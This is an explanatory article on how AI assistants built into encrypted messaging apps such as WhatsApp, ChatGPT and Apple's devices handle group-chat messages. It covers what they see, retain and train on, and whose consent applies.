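# AI assistants in end-to-end encrypted chats: what they see, keep and repeat, and who consents

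## What does end-to-end encryption promise, and where does an assistant fit?

End-to-end encryption (E2EE) ensures that only the sender and intended recipients can read a message, not the company that carries it. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage use it by default, and together they serve billions of people. In the last few years, the companies behind messaging apps and phones have added AI assistants, programs built on large language models that can answer a question in a chat, summarise a thread someone missed or draft a reply. To do this, an assistant needs the conversation in readable form, which E2EE is designed to keep from everyone outside the conversation.

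In November 2026, WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, said that personal messages and calls would stay end-to-end encrypted as the company uses more AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026). Whether WhatsApp is right that nothing has changed depends on what the promise of end-to-end encryption covers and where the assistant sits.

### One message from Alice to Bob

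Suppose Alice writes to Bob, "The scan is on Tuesday." Her phone sends the message to the messaging service's servers, which pass it on to Bob's phone. Without further protection, the service could read it. With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), Alice's phone scrambles the text before sending it, and only a secret key on Bob's phone can unscramble it. Bob's phone created that key, and the service never has a copy. The service therefore carries only the scrambled text, called ciphertext, and that is all anyone would get by breaking into its servers or ordering it to hand over its files.

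A group chat works the same way, with more readers. If Carol and Dan join, their phones also hold keys that open the group's messages, and the service delivers ciphertext to each phone. The readable text is then on four phones, and any of the four people can pass it on.

End-to-end encryption promises that an outsider learns nothing about a message's content, which is a stronger guarantee than "nobody else can read the message" (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025). That paper, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, is by cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers at New York University and Cornell, and is the fullest treatment of how the guarantee fits with AI. Under the formal definition, an outsider who has the ciphertext, the message's length and any realistic amount of computing power cannot guess any property of the content noticeably better than they could without the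 ciphertext. Those properties include the first letter, whether the word "scan" appears, and whether the sender sounds frightened.

The promise has to be that broad because a service that could learn a message's topic and mood without reading it would still know most of what was worth knowing. Nearly everything an assistant produces from a chat, such as a summary, a translation or a suggested reply, is derived from the messages. Knodel and colleagues call these outputs derivatives and count them as E2EE content, so a company that receives only the summary of a chat still receives something the promise covers.

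E2EE does not hide metadata: who writes to whom, when, how often, and how long the messages are. The service can know that Alice wrote to Bob eleven times on Monday night without being able to read the messages. If Bob is an oncologist, that may suggest she has cancer.

E2EE also doesn't control what Bob does with a message after reading it. Knodel and colleagues compare this to an encoded handwritten letter, which a friend can show to anyone after decoding it. They say the comparison fails in one respect: the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas an app can be designed to send readable copies to a server automatically, and most users would never notice. Encryption doesn't prevent this. Users of a popular app are protected by the company's choice not to be able to read their messages, the risk to its reputation if it went back on that choice, and its knowledge that outside experts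 keep examining the app.

### Who counts as a third party

The argument about assistants depends mainly on how *end* and *third party* are defined. Knodel and colleagues define an *end* as the sender or a recipient of a message, and an *endpoint* as that person together with the devices they have set up to send and receive messages. A *third party* is anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient of a particular piece of content. When Alice writes to Bob, the messaging company is a third party, and so is any firm to which it outsources processing.

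The definition applies to each piece of content separately, so the same company can be a third party to one message and not to the next. If Alice asks a cloud assistant about this evening's weather, the assistant is the intended recipient, so neither it nor its owner is a third party to her question. If she asks it to summarise what Bob has been saying, the request is hers to make, but Bob intended his messages for Alice, so by the definition the assistant's owner is a third party to them. Most of the hard cases combine a user's own request with someone else's messages in this way.

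*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) describes AI features as putting pressure on E2EE by stretching the meaning of "end". Listing an assistant among the people in a chat stretches what an end is, while treating a company's server as an extension of the user's phone stretches where it is. The longer paper rejects the second stretch outright. It counts processing as local only if it happens entirely on the user's physical device, which excludes even a private cloud container reserved for one user.

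With these terms Knodel and colleagues sort apps into five categories. The placings date from March 2025.

| Category | What it means | Apps placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict E2EE | No third party sees or uses any E2EE content, whatever the settings | No major app |
| 2. E2EE in current practice | The same, except for small conveniences that each user can switch off | Signal, WhatsApp |
| 3. E2EE with opt out | Strong E2EE exists, but it is off by default or users can turn it off | Zoom |
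| 4. E2EE options available | E2EE covers limited features, and no setting protects all the main content | Telegram |
| 5. No E2EE | Everything else, including apps that use weaker kinds of encryption | None named |

Signal and WhatsApp fall outside the top category because of conveniences such as link previews, where a third party handles the link to fetch the picture, and WhatsApp's option to back up without E2EE. Experts still call such apps end-to-end encrypted, and the paper does not dispute this.

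It does not extend the same tolerance to assistants, which may process much of a conversation. An app that adds one has to be graded again. If the assistant is fully compatible with E2EE, the app keeps its category. If it is not, an app from either of the top two categories drops to Category 3 when the assistant is off by default or can be turned off for the whole app. The app drops to Category 4 when the assistant is on by default and users can disable it only in particular places, such as single chats, and to Category 5 when they cannot disable it at all. WhatsApp's Category 2 grade is based on its features before the addition of Meta AI, the assistant built by WhatsApp's owner, and the paper leaves readers to regrade the app with the assistant included.

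The scheme has a weakness in group chats because it is based on what each user can switch off in their own use of the app. Even if Alice switches off everything she can, Bob's settings still apply to his copy of her message.

### Training on messages, and processing them

Knodel and colleagues argue that a company cannot train a shared model on encrypted chats without breaking the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, however careful it is. A shared model is one that people outside the conversation can also query. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the private messages, so both the parameters and the model's answers are derived from those messages. A stranger who queries the model therefore receives something computed in part from Alice's message to Bob. This breaks the guarantee even if the company keeps the parameters secret.

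The definitional point matters in practice because language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word in ordinary use, and researchers have shown that deliberate querying can extract more. The usual remedies reduce this leakage but don't eliminate it. Federated learning, for instance, keeps the raw messages on people's phones but sends out model updates computed from them, and the finished model still depends on the messages.

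Differential privacy is the most instructive case because it comes with a number. It limits how far any one entry in the data can change the result. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single entry, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where ε is the privacy loss the designer will accept. E2EE would require ε = 0. At that value the two probabilities are equal, so swapping any message for another changes nothing, and by swapping them one at a time one could replace the whole dataset without affecting the model. The model would have learned nothing from the messages. de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, in *AI Assistants*, a summary by some of the same researchers, put it as a contrast between a scale and a switch: data has E2EE protection or it does not.

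This shows that training a shared model on E2EE content is incompatible with the promise. It does not show that a model trained with a very small ε would hurt anyone. A company could honestly offer such a model, but it could no longer call the messages end-to-end encrypted without qualification. A model that serves one user and learns only from that user's data can pass the test if the service keeps each user's data strictly apart and protects it properly. When the paper appeared, the major platforms kept E2EE messages out of training, but its authors worried that a shortage of good training text would tempt companies to reconsider.

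Knodel and colleagues allow more for processing a message to answer a request than for training on it. Their first condition is to use on-device processing wherever possible, with the AI model running entirely on the user's own phone or computer. They regard this as fully compatible with E2EE, since the text never leaves an endpoint. But phones can run only fairly small models. If the processing has to happen elsewhere, two more conditions apply: no third party may be able to see or use the content, or anything derived from it, without breaking encryption, and the service may use a user's content only to fulfil that user's requests. The last condition rules out keeping logs for analytics or product improvement. In a group chat, where Alice's request may involve Bob's content, the wording doesn't make clear which of them is "that user".

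One known technique, fully homomorphic encryption, would meet the encryption condition while running a large model on a server. It lets a computer calculate on scrambled data and return a scrambled answer. But the paper cites an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, that this would cost about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model.

Companies have instead built secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a server, meant to keep data and code from the server's own operator. The model works on readable text inside it, so protection depends on the chip's design, whereas E2EE relies on a hard mathematical problem. Such designs have a history of flaws. Knodel and colleagues consider enclaves a substantial improvement over ordinary servers but do not accept them as E2EE, so under their grading rule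 an app that sends chats to an enclave can rank no higher than Category 3. Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited WhatsApp's enclave system before launch, is also cautious. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that compromised the app's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched.

### Green's response

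Knodel and colleagues refer readers to a commentary by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. Green warmly welcomed the paper but said he did not agree with every conclusion. He did not list the ones he rejects, but the differences show in how he frames the problem.

In Green's view, E2EE keeps the text of a message from everyone except the participants' devices and anyone the participants or their devices share it with. By this definition, a phone that decrypts Bob's messages and uploads them to its manufacturer has not technically broken E2EE, though it may well have broken the manufacturer's promise to its customers, which is usually much broader. His test case is a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages in readable form. The question is whether the encryption notice at the top of the chat still describes how WhatsApp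 treats the other members' data. Green sees this as a matter of informed consent, and he does not expect the law to help much.

He agrees that an enclave gives a far weaker guarantee than encryption. But he expects the strongest models to stay out of reach of most phones, and given that, he would like other companies to copy the enclave system Apple had built. (Meta announced one for WhatsApp in April 2025.)

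Green and the paper differ most over on-device processing, which the paper treats as the safe case. Green worries that once a capable agent on the phone has read everything, it no longer matters where the model runs, only who gets to ask it questions. He had been following British and European proposals to make services scan private messages for illegal material, and he imagines the police questioning a suspect's own assistant, with only the answer leaving the phone. By Knodel and colleagues' definitions, that answer is a derivative, so sending it would break the promise of end-to-end encryption. Green fears that demanding such answers will become more tempting once the technology exists. The paper is closer to him on this point than its verdict on local models suggests, since it warns that access built for a helpful assistant could also be used to track people.

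Green's looser definition also invites an objection to the whole worry, which is that Alice can already paste Bob's messages into a chatbot. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes a similar point about screenshots, and calls the matter a problem of human trust more than of technology. Knodel and colleagues concede that pasting does not violate E2EE. But they reply that pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in feature makes the same disclosure routine, with encouragement from the company that promised not to read the messages. This argument seems right for features the messaging company supplies, but weaker for software from another company, which never promised Bob anything.

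### How an assistant gets in

The most visible way to bring an assistant into a chat is to mention it. When someone types @Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat, everyone there sees both the question and the answer. In early 2025, the app listed Meta AI first among the names that appear after the @ sign, much as if it were another member. The use of mentions may be changing. In September 2026, The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) described users' complaints that mentions had stopped working in groups, which WhatsApp had not confirmed. In a separate one-to-one chat, Meta AI receives only what its user types there, so it gains no access to other people's conversations. But the chat looks enough like an ordinary one that people may assume it has the same encryption.

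A member of a chat can also consult an assistant privately, for example by asking it to summarise unread messages, and the other members see nothing. WhatsApp's Side Chat, a panel for asking Meta AI about a chat, works this way. Meta built its enclave system to handle requests about private messages. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) presents the system as an optional feature that processes messages where neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access them.

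Software on the phone or computer can also read messages after the app has decrypted them, from the screen, notifications or stored files. The messaging service need not be involved. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, summarise and answer conversations in Apple's Messages app. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that it works through existing Mac permissions, including access to the whole disk, and that only the person installing it has to agree. According to OpenAI, the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them, and what it reads stays on the Mac unless the user saves the conversation to the cloud. That claim is about where the text is stored; OpenAI still processes the conversation to answer, as Freedom of the Press Foundation notes.

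The security experts Sataua interviewed disagreed about how bad this is. Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware because the people writing to its user will never know it is there. Dave Richardson of the security firm Lookout thought "spyware" was too strong a word for something that is off by default and asks permission, but he agreed that using it means losing many of the benefits of E2EE.

Apple's own assistant takes the same route but has different protections. Siri AI, announced in June 2026, can use messages stored on the phone and whatever is on the screen, according to iPhone J.D.'s *Why lawyers will love iOS 27*. It handles some requests on the device and sends harder ones to Apple's enclave servers. Apple (2026) states that nobody can access the data there and that nothing is stored.

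A messaging app can do little about software of this kind, and the five categories do not cover it, because they grade apps and the reading happens outside the app. Signal could stay in Category 2 on a phone whose operating system reads every Signal message. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has been saying for some time that this defeats the purpose of the app. Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) quotes her telling a conference in Helsinki in November 2025 that an agent with that kind of access "really nullifies our reason for being".

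## What does an assistant see and keep when someone mentions it in a group?

In the same WhatsApp group of Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, Bob writes that he can't make dinner on Friday because he has a scan. Carol types, "@Meta AI find us a restaurant near the station for Saturday." All four see her question and the answer, and Meta receives the question too. It is less clear whether Meta also receives Bob's message.

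According to WhatsApp's published rule, Meta can read only messages that mention @Meta AI or that someone deliberately shares with it. Two Indian fact-checkers, Factly in *Meta AI cannot access WhatsApp groups, individual chats, or contact details* (2025) and The Quint, reported this after checking WhatsApp's Help Center in 2025. WhatsApp gives much the same account in its 2026 answers to privacy questions, saying that Meta receives what "you or others" send the assistant and that Meta AI does not see the other messages. Only a person in the chat, not WhatsApp or Meta, can start the exchange.

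An earlier message can still reach Meta if someone passes it on. Users can forward messages to Meta AI, and WABetaInfo, a site that follows test versions of WhatsApp, has described a shortcut for asking the assistant about a selected message. The assistant can't see that message until the user presses send. If Carol selected Bob's message about the scan and pressed send, Meta would get it.

The remaining question is whether the assistant also receives messages nobody chose to pass on, such as the ten lines before the mention. DroidApp's *WhatsApp chain message about Meta AI is incorrect* (2026), which draws on the Belgian broadcaster VRT, reports that Meta says the chatbot receives "relevant messages" without making clear how much context that includes. Hart van Nederland's *Kettingbericht gaat rond op WhatsApp* (2026) also reports that it is not fully clear which information is sent with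 a request. The Help Center's wording probably deserves more weight, because it is more specific and rules out the surrounding conversation. Encryption also helps a little, because Meta could get Bob's message only if a member's phone sent it, but Carol can't easily see what her phone sends.

Carol's exchange with Meta AI is not end-to-end encrypted, as EFF, the American digital-rights group, explained in 2025. Meta receives her question and writes the answer, so it could read both even if encryption kept outsiders away. Meta could have sent mentions through Private Processing, its enclave system, but it doesn't, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI*. It does use the system for Side Chat, where one member asks the assistant privately, and it promises that it can't read those questions.

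The restaurant question is easy to classify because Carol wrote it for Meta AI. "Bob has a scan on Friday, what should we bring him?" would be harder, because Carol wrote the message but the news in it is Bob's. He will see that she has shared it, but only after it has been sent.

### How long Meta keeps it, and what it may do with it

Under WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Europe, in force since July, WhatsApp deletes ordinary messages from its servers once it has delivered them, and keeps undelivered ones in encrypted form for up to 30 days. When someone uses another Meta product through WhatsApp, the provider of that product may receive information about a person from "you or others", and the provider's own terms then govern that information. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2021), which still applies outside Europe, contains nearly the same clause.

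Meta's own terms set no fixed retention period. Under the 2025 text of its *Privacy Policy*, Meta keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, and decides case by case how long that is. Meta updated the policy in July 2026. The notice quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes, mentions agentic AI and personalised AI experiences but not retention. WhatsApp advises people to send Meta AI only what they are comfortable with it remembering. This is good advice for Carol, but it doesn't help Bob if she sends his message.

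Human reviewers may read these exchanges. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), a post it has since updated, Meta says it uses people and automated tools to review interactions with its AI, partly to keep personal information out of the models' answers and partly to improve the models. Users can delete their AI messages by typing "/reset-ai" in a conversation. Meta also says it won't use deleted AI conversations for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), but that wording doesn't cover models it has already trained. Since the command deletes the user's own AI messages, Bob would presumably need Carol to remove anything of his that she had quoted.

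Meta AI also has a memory feature, which recalls details about a user in later conversations. PhoneArena reported that when the feature launched in the United States and Canada, Meta said it would draw on one-to-one chats and not on groups. So what Carol asks in the group should not come up later in her private chats with Meta AI. This limits how Meta personalises answers, but doesn't show how long Meta stores the group exchange.

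Meta may also train its AIs on messages shared with them. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta promises not to train its AIs on private messages "unless you or someone in the chat" chooses to share them with those AIs. It added a note in March 2026 to make clear that it may train on messages shared this way. Under Meta's rule, if Carol shares Bob's message, her decision alone makes it possible training material, whereas Knodel and colleagues would still count Meta as a third party to what Bob wrote.

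Bob has few ways to object. In *WhatsApp AI Training Opt-Out Guide*, written for a company that sells data-removal services, Martisiute (2026) found no WhatsApp setting for opting out of AI training. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta let people opt out only in Europe and Brazil. The 2025 version of Meta's objection form covers a person's public information and "your interactions with AI at Meta features". A private message that Carol forwarded doesn't clearly fall under either. Meta might still honour Bob's objection, but the form doesn't commit it to doing so.

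The rules on advertising are less clear. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, compared versions of Facebook's privacy policy and found that Meta now records what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages the user may have shared. Meta can use information it collects across its products to personalise features, content and ads. WhatsApp says that personal messages are not used for ads, and Meta says that using its AI on WhatsApp does not link a person's account there to their Facebook account. These statements leave some doubt about whether Meta could use a message shared with the assistant for ads, particularly when users have linked their accounts.

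### The chain message

Many WhatsApp users have probably seen a more alarming account. *Viral WhatsApp message claims AI on the platform is a privacy threat* (Namibia Fact Check, 2025) quotes one version, which says that AI is available on WhatsApp "as of today" and "has access to all chats". According to the message, unless users act, the AI can open group messages, see phone numbers and take personal information from the phone. The message tells users to switch on Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that blocks AI features in a chat.

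A warning that Meta AI can read WhatsApp group chats has been circulating since about July 2025, and its date keeps changing. In June 2026, the German version gave group administrators "until Saturday" to act, according to ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026). In the Dutch version a week later, Meta AI had supposedly been reading along since the previous Saturday. By autumn, the French version gave 3 October as the start date, according to Carballeda's *Non Meta IA ne va pas se mettre à lire vos messages* (2026).

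The fact-checkers are right that this is false. Hart van Nederland found no change in WhatsApp's policy on the supposed date, and Meta AI had already been available in the Netherlands for more than a year. The assistant does not read chats on its own and can't collect members' contact details from them. WhatsApp issued a clarification in August 2025. tuenews' *Meta AI Cannot Access WhatsApp Chats* (2026) reports that Germany's federal data protection authority also rejects the claim. German consumer advice centres recommend deleting the message instead of forwarding it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *WhatsApp* (2026).

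Some of the corrections understate what Meta AI can see in a group. Hart van Nederland wrote that Meta AI has no access to messages in group chats, but then explained that it receives the messages it needs for an answer once users activate it. Someone who reads only Factly's headline would also conclude that nothing in a group can reach Meta. The chain message names a useful setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, but gives the wrong reason for using it. Encryption already keeps Meta AI from reading every conversation. The setting stops members from calling the assistant into the chat, as heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* confirms.

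Meta AI reads nothing in a group until a member sends it something. Meta may then keep what the member sent and use it to train its AI.

### Bots that read the whole group

Other messaging platforms have had bots in group chats for years. Outside developers usually run these bots, which translate messages, check links for scams or answer simple commands. Meta AI is supposed to receive only what people send it, but a group bot may receive every message in the group.

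In *Bots can Snoop*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how many messages a bot can read beyond those it needs. They drew on a public collection of 1.5 million messages from four groups on Discord, a chat platform, and studied one bot closely. It served a programming group and replied with a link to a tutorial when someone typed a command beginning with "?go". Of the group's 246,685 messages, 580 began with that command. Judging by its source code, the bot could read all the others too, about 424 irrelevant messages for each relevant one. In one of these messages, a user had pasted an error log containing an email address. The bot also received each sender's username and permanent ID, which it didn't need to send tutorial links.

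A bot that can identify who is speaking can recognise the same person in other groups, much as advertising cookies track people across websites. To see how often this could happen, the researchers analysed data from 27,800 public Telegram channels. Telegram hides most messages from bots by default, but 718 of the 1,577 bots they examined had that protection turned off. About 3.6% of the users, or 42,508 people, shared more than one group with the same one of these bots. Such a bot could build a profile of someone by combining small amounts of information from each group.

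These figures measure what the bots could see, not whether their developers misused it. They come from public groups between 2015 and 2020, before language models were common in chats, and the 0.24% describes a single bot, whose developers restricted its access in 2022. The figures might be quite different for a private family group with an AI assistant. The abstract slightly overstates the Telegram result by presenting it as a 3.6% chance of recognition whenever a user joins a new group with bots. The researchers counted the share of users who had met a bot repeatedly.

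A simple fix is to show a bot only the messages meant for it. Telegram does this by default on its server, but a server has to read messages to sort them. Chou and colleagues built bots to test several platforms and found that Telegram, Slack and Discord all filtered messages but did not use E2EE. LINE offered encrypted groups but switched the encryption off when a bot joined, and gave the bot every message. WhatsApp, Signal and Viber had no official support for group bots, so the study did not test Meta AI. Unofficial bots on those apps pose as ordinary users and can read whatever an ordinary user can.

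Keybase, a smaller encrypted service, came closest to a solution. It encrypted messages for the bot with a separate key, so the bot couldn't decrypt ordinary messages. The bot still learned the sender's username, and the researchers think the design probably can't restore secrecy after someone steals a key.

The proposed SnoopGuard system moves the filter to the sender's device. Each bot comes with a *trigger function*, a rule that returns 1 for a message the bot should see and 0 for any other. For a link-checking bot, the rule might return 1 whenever a message contains a web address. It could also be a box for the sender to tick. The sender's app applies the rule before it encrypts the message. If the result is 1, the bot gets a copy it can open. If it is 0, only the people in the group can open the message, even if the bot gets the ciphertext.

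Modern group encryption keeps replacing its keys so that a stolen key soon stops working, and every member has to follow the changes. A bot that misses most of the messages would lose track of the keys. SnoopGuard therefore gives each bot its own key with the group, which changes only when a message goes to that bot or the bot updates it. It also hides the sender from the bot. Key updates normally reveal which member made them, because the new keys lie along a path through a tree in which each member has a fixed place. SnoopGuard puts the people on one branch and the bots on another, and shows a bot only the top of the people's branch, which reveals that someone in the group wrote to the bot, but not who.

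With SnoopGuard, the number of cryptographic operations needed to send a message in a group of n people and m bots grows as log n + m. Under the current standard for group encryption it grows as log(n + m), so each additional bot adds more work with SnoopGuard. The extra work hardly matters in a normal group. With 50 people and 10 bots, the prototype took about 10 milliseconds per message on a desktop computer.

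Parts of SnoopGuard's design would suit Meta AI. A trigger rule that members could inspect would settle what "relevant messages" means, though it would help less when someone asks for a summary, because every message in the thread is then relevant. SnoopGuard's anonymity would be lost, because it relies on the messaging service and the bot not colluding, and Meta owns both WhatsApp and Meta AI.

### ChatGPT's group chats

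OpenAI tried the reverse arrangement, in which people joined the assistant's chat. It launched group chats in four countries in November 2025 and opened them to users worldwide a week later. ChatGPT was in each chat from the start. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), it followed the conversation and decided when to reply, although a member could mention it to ensure an answer. It could also refer to members' profile photos. The chats weren't end-to-end encrypted, and could hardly have been, since OpenAI had to be able to read every message for its cloud assistant to follow the conversation.

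Members had a say in who else joined. A group could have up to 20 people, and any member could share the invitation link. Newcomers had to accept the invitation, everyone could see who was in the group, and members could remove anyone except the group's creator. If a user added someone to an existing conversation with ChatGPT, the app copied that conversation into the new group, including anything the user had already told ChatGPT there.

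In these groups, ChatGPT did not form memories from what members said or use what it already remembered about them, so it would not bring up Carol's private chats in front of Bob. OpenAI still kept the group conversation. The company has been winding the feature down since 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Nobody can create or join a group any more. Existing members can still open their history, and those outside the UK can keep writing while messaging remains on. OpenAI has given no date for deleting the old chats.

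OpenAI's general rule, as stated in 2024, was that it may use what people provide to ChatGPT to improve its models unless they turn this off. The launch post for group chats contains no more specific rule about training. If Bob had turned training off and Carol had not, it is unclear whose choice applied to their conversation.

The table sets these arrangements beside an ordinary encrypted group.

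| Arrangement | What the assistant sees | Who else can read it | How long the company keeps it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp group, nobody calls Meta AI | Nothing | The members | WhatsApp deletes its encrypted copy of a message after delivery | No |
| @Meta AI mention in a WhatsApp group | The mention and anything a member shares with it; Meta also speaks of "relevant messages" | The members and Meta, including its reviewers | No fixed period; users can delete their own AI messages | Yes, with a right to object in some regions |
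| Outside developer's bot on Discord or Telegram | Anything from single commands to every message, depending on its permissions | The members, the developer and the platform | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
| ChatGPT group chat (closed to new groups since July 2026) | Every message | The members and OpenAI | History remains available; no deletion date announced | Allowed by OpenAI's general rule unless a user turns it off; no specific rule for groups |

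## What does an assistant see when one member consults it privately?

Carol comes home to sixty unread group messages, including Bob's news about his scan. She can read them or ask Meta AI for a summary without anyone else finding out. WhatsApp has three features for consulting the assistant privately about a chat: message summaries, Writing Help and Side Chat. All three send requests to Private Processing, Meta's enclave system, where Meta says it can't read them. They differ in how much of other people's writing they use.

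### Summaries and suggested replies

Carol taps the unread count and chooses "Summarize privately" to get a short bulleted list, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Now Summarizes Your Unread Messages Using AI* (2025). The assistant summarises the unread messages in that chat, all of which other people wrote. WhatsApp launched the feature, which is off by default, in English in the United States in June 2025, and by October was extending it to what it called select markets.

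WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) promises that neither Meta nor WhatsApp sees the messages, and that nobody else in the chat can see that Carol summarised them. It concludes that "your privacy is protected at all times". The second promise protects Carol's privacy from Bob but does nothing for Bob, whose messages she has sent to an assistant.

According to EFF, if anyone in a chat uses the feature, the text of the chat goes through Meta's servers, although Meta says it can't view the content. EFF adds that the feature is opt-in. But even if Bob never turns it on, his messages will still go through those servers whenever Carol asks for a summary.

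In a large group, one person's decision not to use summaries makes very little difference to whether the group's messages are processed. Suppose each other member independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of summarising a given day's messages. In a group of n people, the chance that at least one other member does so is 1 − 0.95^(n−1), which is 14% in a group of four and 92% in a group of fifty. Even a fairly unpopular feature would process most of what people write in big groups.

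When Writing Help launched in August 2025, it used only the user's own text. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) describes how users start a draft, tap a pencil icon and get the draft back in another style, such as professional, funny or supportive. Seven months later, WhatsApp's *New feature roundup* (2026) announced that Writing Help could also draft a reply "based on your conversation", which requires Bob's messages as well as Carol's. The announcement doesn't mention asking existing users for permission again, so someone who turned the tool on to fix their own sentences may now have one that also reads their friends' messages.

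Unlike a summary, a suggested reply can reach Bob. Carol can edit it first, and if she sends it, it arrives as her message. Neither announcement mentions a label telling him where the words came from. TechRound argues that the main issue here is how relationships change when an algorithm helps choose people's words, more than data safety. Suppose Bob writes that he is frightened about the scan and gets a kind answer that Meta AI drafted. Even if no Meta employee ever sees the exchange, he may feel misled about whom he was talking to.

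Carol can see what her phone has sent in an in-app report, described in Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). The report lists the messages the phone sent, the name of the chat, the time and the answer. It redacts messages that are no longer available and leaves out those from locked chats. It is off by default and covers only its owner's requests, so Bob's report would not show that Carol's phone had sent his message.

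The same white paper states that Meta can't make the phone share anything with Private Processing unless the user acts first. The system also keeps no history, so if Carol asks a follow-up question, her phone has to resend the earlier part of her conversation with the assistant. This limits what Meta's servers hold between questions, but Carol can continue the conversation for as long as she likes.

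### Side Chat and Incognito Chat

WhatsApp began testing Side Chat in June 2026. A member swipes left in a chat to open a panel, where they can ask the assistant almost anything about the conversation, including for a summary of recent messages, an explanation of something they didn't understand or help with a reply. According to WABetaInfo, the assistant takes context from the chat, so the member doesn't have to copy anything. It is unclear how far back that context goes.

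A summary covers whatever the group talked about, but a member can also ask any question, including one about a single person. Carol could ask whether Bob sounds ill or seems annoyed with her. The answer would be a guess about Bob that he never wrote down and can't see. Like a summary, it is a derivative of his messages, but he would probably mind it more.

It is also unclear when the assistant starts reading. Jordan News' *WhatsApp Tests "Side Chat" Feature to Discreetly Consult AI* reports that the panel offers suggested questions, which WhatsApp generates from the conversation. Unless the phone can generate these by itself, opening the panel may send messages to the enclave before Carol has asked anything. That would fit Meta's rule, since opening the panel is a user action, but Carol could open it by accident.

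When the test began, very few people on Android and iOS had Side Chat. WhatsApp planned to add more accounts over the following weeks but gave no date for a general release. Jordan News also describes the feature as a test, and it is unclear how many people can use it now.

In the June test, Side Chat did not work in chats with disappearing messages or in chats with Advanced Chat Privacy switched on. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out restricted chats on Android beta* (2026) reports that WhatsApp is now replacing Advanced Chat Privacy with a setting called Restricted Chat. Because Private Processing stores nothing, WABetaInfo says the restriction on disappearing messages is there to respect the intent behind them. If that is WhatsApp's reasoning, the company concedes that people can reasonably not want an assistant in their conversation even when it can't read the messages and nothing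 is stored. People in ordinary chats might feel the same way, but WhatsApp allows Side Chat in those chats unless someone changes the setting.

Meta had launched Incognito Chat a month earlier, on 13 May 2026. It also uses Private Processing, but it is a separate conversation between one person and Meta AI, with no access to that person's other chats. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. TechRepublic also found that on 19 August Meta's launch page still described the feature as rolling out. Quartz (2026) reported that at launch the feature handled only text and ran on a newer model than the compact ones behind message summaries.

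Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat and Side Chat and promised that Private Processing would protect both. For Incognito Chat, that is most of what a reader needs to know, because the user supplies the words. Carol could still reveal that Bob has a scan, but only by choosing to type it. In Side Chat, the assistant can learn about the scan from Bob's own message while Carol is asking about dinner.

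| Feature | Other members' messages it uses | Can the other members see it? | Can Meta read it, by its own account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Meta AI mention | Those a member shares with it | Yes | Yes |
| Message summary | The unread messages in the chat | No | No |
| Writing Help | None at launch; the conversation, for replies suggested since March 2026 | Only the reply, if the user sends it | No |
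| Side Chat (in testing) | Messages from that chat; how many is unclear | No | No |
| Incognito Chat | None, unless the user types them in | No | No |

WhatsApp currently makes people choose between privacy from Meta and openness among the members. Bob and Meta can both see a mention. Meta says it can't read a Side Chat, but Bob doesn't know that the chat happened. Bob would have both privacy and openness if Meta processed visible mentions in the enclave, but WhatsApp doesn't offer that option.

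Bob benefits when the whole group can see the assistant being used. If Meta AI wrongly tells the group that his scan is on Saturday, he can correct it. If Carol reads the same error in a private summary, she may offer to drive him on the wrong day, and neither of them will know why. When Bob can see that someone has called the assistant, he can also ask them not to do it again, or say less himself.

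Meta may want to give its Muse assistant more of people's chats than this. Reports in October 2026 described unreleased code linking Muse to encrypted chat history. Unreleased features often change or never appear, so the reports are weak evidence about which messages Muse would receive or whether it would process them on the phone.

### Assistants that come with the phone or computer

Even if Carol never uses any of these features, an assistant might still read the group's messages, because her phone or computer has a built-in one that can read messages after the app decrypts them.

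Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features released in October 2024, shortens long notifications and summarises threads in Apple's Messages app. It can also summarise notifications from other apps, including one from Signal that shows Bob's message on Carol's phone. Carol can prevent this by setting Signal to leave the text out of notifications, but Bob can't do it for her. Apple runs these summaries on the device, so they don't weaken the encryption, but they can be wrong. In January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news apps after its software had put false headlines under the BBC's name. Bob couldn't complain about a bad summary of his message as the BBC could, because he would never see it.

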